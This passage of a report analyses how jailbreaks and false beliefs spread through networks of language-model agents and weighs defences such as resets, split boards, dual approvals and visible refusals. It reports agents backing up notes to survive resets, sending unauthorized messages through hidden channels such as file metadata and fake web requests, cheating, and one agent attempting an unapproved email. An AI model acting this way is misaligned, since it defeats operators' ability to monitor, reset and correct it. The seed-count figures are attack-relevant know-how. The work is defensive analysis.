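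Agents can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a model judged teammates in the card game Hanabi. Some teammates were harder to judge than others, and that difference alone would make three copies err together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent observers would.

Reading the same evidence creates a further limit, which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) sets out mathematically. Let σ² be the variance of the error in the evidence, ν² the variance of each agent's error in reading it, and γ the correlation between the agents' reading errors. However many agents read the evidence, the information they provide can't exceed

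1 / (σ² + γν²)

For example, if both variances are 1 and γ is 0.5, one agent provides 0.5 units of information, and any number of agents together provide at most 0.67.

People in a tightly knit group also share sources and mistakes, so the difference is partly one of degree, though no group of friends consists of copies of one person. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting. Even adding a judge that could read the original material didn't bring acceptance below half.

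### Resets and hidden links

An operator can restore an AI agent to an earlier state, which is impossible with a person who has joined an extremist movement. This would be a powerful defence if it also removed everything that had influenced the agent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, notes that attacks last longer when they reach an agent's memory. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) adds that shared memory makes an attack on a group much harder to undo than an attack on a single agent.

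Suppose all 100 agents on a board have adopted, and an operator resets 98 of them but leaves the other two and their posts. Under the two-contact rule, those two are enough to make the other 98 adopt again in one round. Under the quarter rule, resetting 76 is enough to prevent this, because the remaining 24 make up less than a quarter of each agent's 99 contacts. Even resetting all 100 may fail if their old posts stay on the board under their names.

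In July, some agents seem to have backed up their notes on the board to recover them after a reset. A habit learned in training would also survive a reset.

Unlike human friendships, the connections between agents are chosen by developers, but agents can add links of their own. Besides the main board, the agents in July left messages in other directories, in the descriptive fields of stored files, and in requests for nonexistent web pages, whose names the shared service recorded. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized messages on that service. The rest could still matter, because a message that works in a single contact can spread through just one link.

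### Defences that help against one rule and not another

The next table gives the likely effects of four defences, inferred from the strict rules and the earlier cases. Nobody has tested all four together.

| Defence | One contact is enough | Two contacts needed | A quarter needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer contacts per agent | Helps | Helps | Can make things worse |
| A protected orchestrator | Helps | Makes little difference | Helps |
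| Verified, independent sources | Helps mainly with tracing | Helps | Helps |
| Visible refusals | Help mainly as a warning | Help if agents give them weight | Help if agents give them weight |

The cases conflict most over reducing the number of contacts. By the earlier formula for a large random network with one round of influence, cutting each agent's contacts from ten to four makes it harder for a jailbreak to spread, raising the success rate it needs from 11% to 33%. But under the quarter rule, the same cut would make agents easier to persuade, because an agent with ten contacts needs three adopters among them, while an agent with four needs only one.

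Splitting a shared board is a better compromise. Suppose the 100 agents use ten boards of ten, arranged in a chain, and one agent from each board can also post on the next. If a whole board adopts, agents on the next board see only one adopter among ten contacts, which is too few under the two-contact or the quarter rule. A jailbreak could still pass along the whole chain, but an operator would have only nine links to watch or cut. The drawback is that three seeds are enough to turn one small board under the quarter rule, compared with 25 for the large one.

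An orchestrator needs more protection than any worker, as the hub of any star does. Spreading contacts more evenly would make a network less dependent on its hubs. This can make the network harder to attack for someone who knows where the hubs are, but slightly easier for someone who doesn't. When Passaro and colleagues moved from their most uneven network to one where agents had similar numbers of contacts, the median critical mass rose from 3% to 6% for committed agents at the hubs but fell from 16% to 13% for those at random positions.

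Workers could also have contacts besides the orchestrator. With four independent reviewers, the orchestrator is one of a worker's five contacts, or 20%, so under the quarter rule it can't turn the worker by itself. But each reviewer is also another route for a jailbreak. Reviewers could be limited to fixed responses, such as "approve" or "object", to avoid this. A worker could then see that reviewers disagree, but their messages would have no room for a jailbreak.

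Agents that weigh their peers' opinions should count independent sources rather than names. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that discounts votes that depend on other agents' votes. Agents could also record which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections they added themselves, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests. These measures do little against a jailbreak, which can come from a verified peer that an attacker has subverted. Reliable records of who sent what would still help an operator find the source of the jailbreak and decide which agents to reset.

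Refusals could help other agents resist persuasion if those agents can see them. DeepSeek agents cheated less often when a peer openly reported the problem, and in July a single open veto stopped an agent from emailing a dataset's owner. But the one refusal to join the attack that Wijk and colleagues describe appears only in the agent's private reasoning. An open refusal won't stop a jailbreak from working on the next reader, but it could prompt a human to remove the message. Refusals need the same verification as endorsements, or an attacker could use fake accounts to block a genuine warning.

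Software outside the agents can also require two approvals before a dangerous action, so that subverting one agent isn't enough to get it approved. If a jailbreak fools each reviewer 40% of the time, two independent reviewers would both approve the action in 16% of cases. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and always make the same mistake, both would still approve it in 40% of cases.
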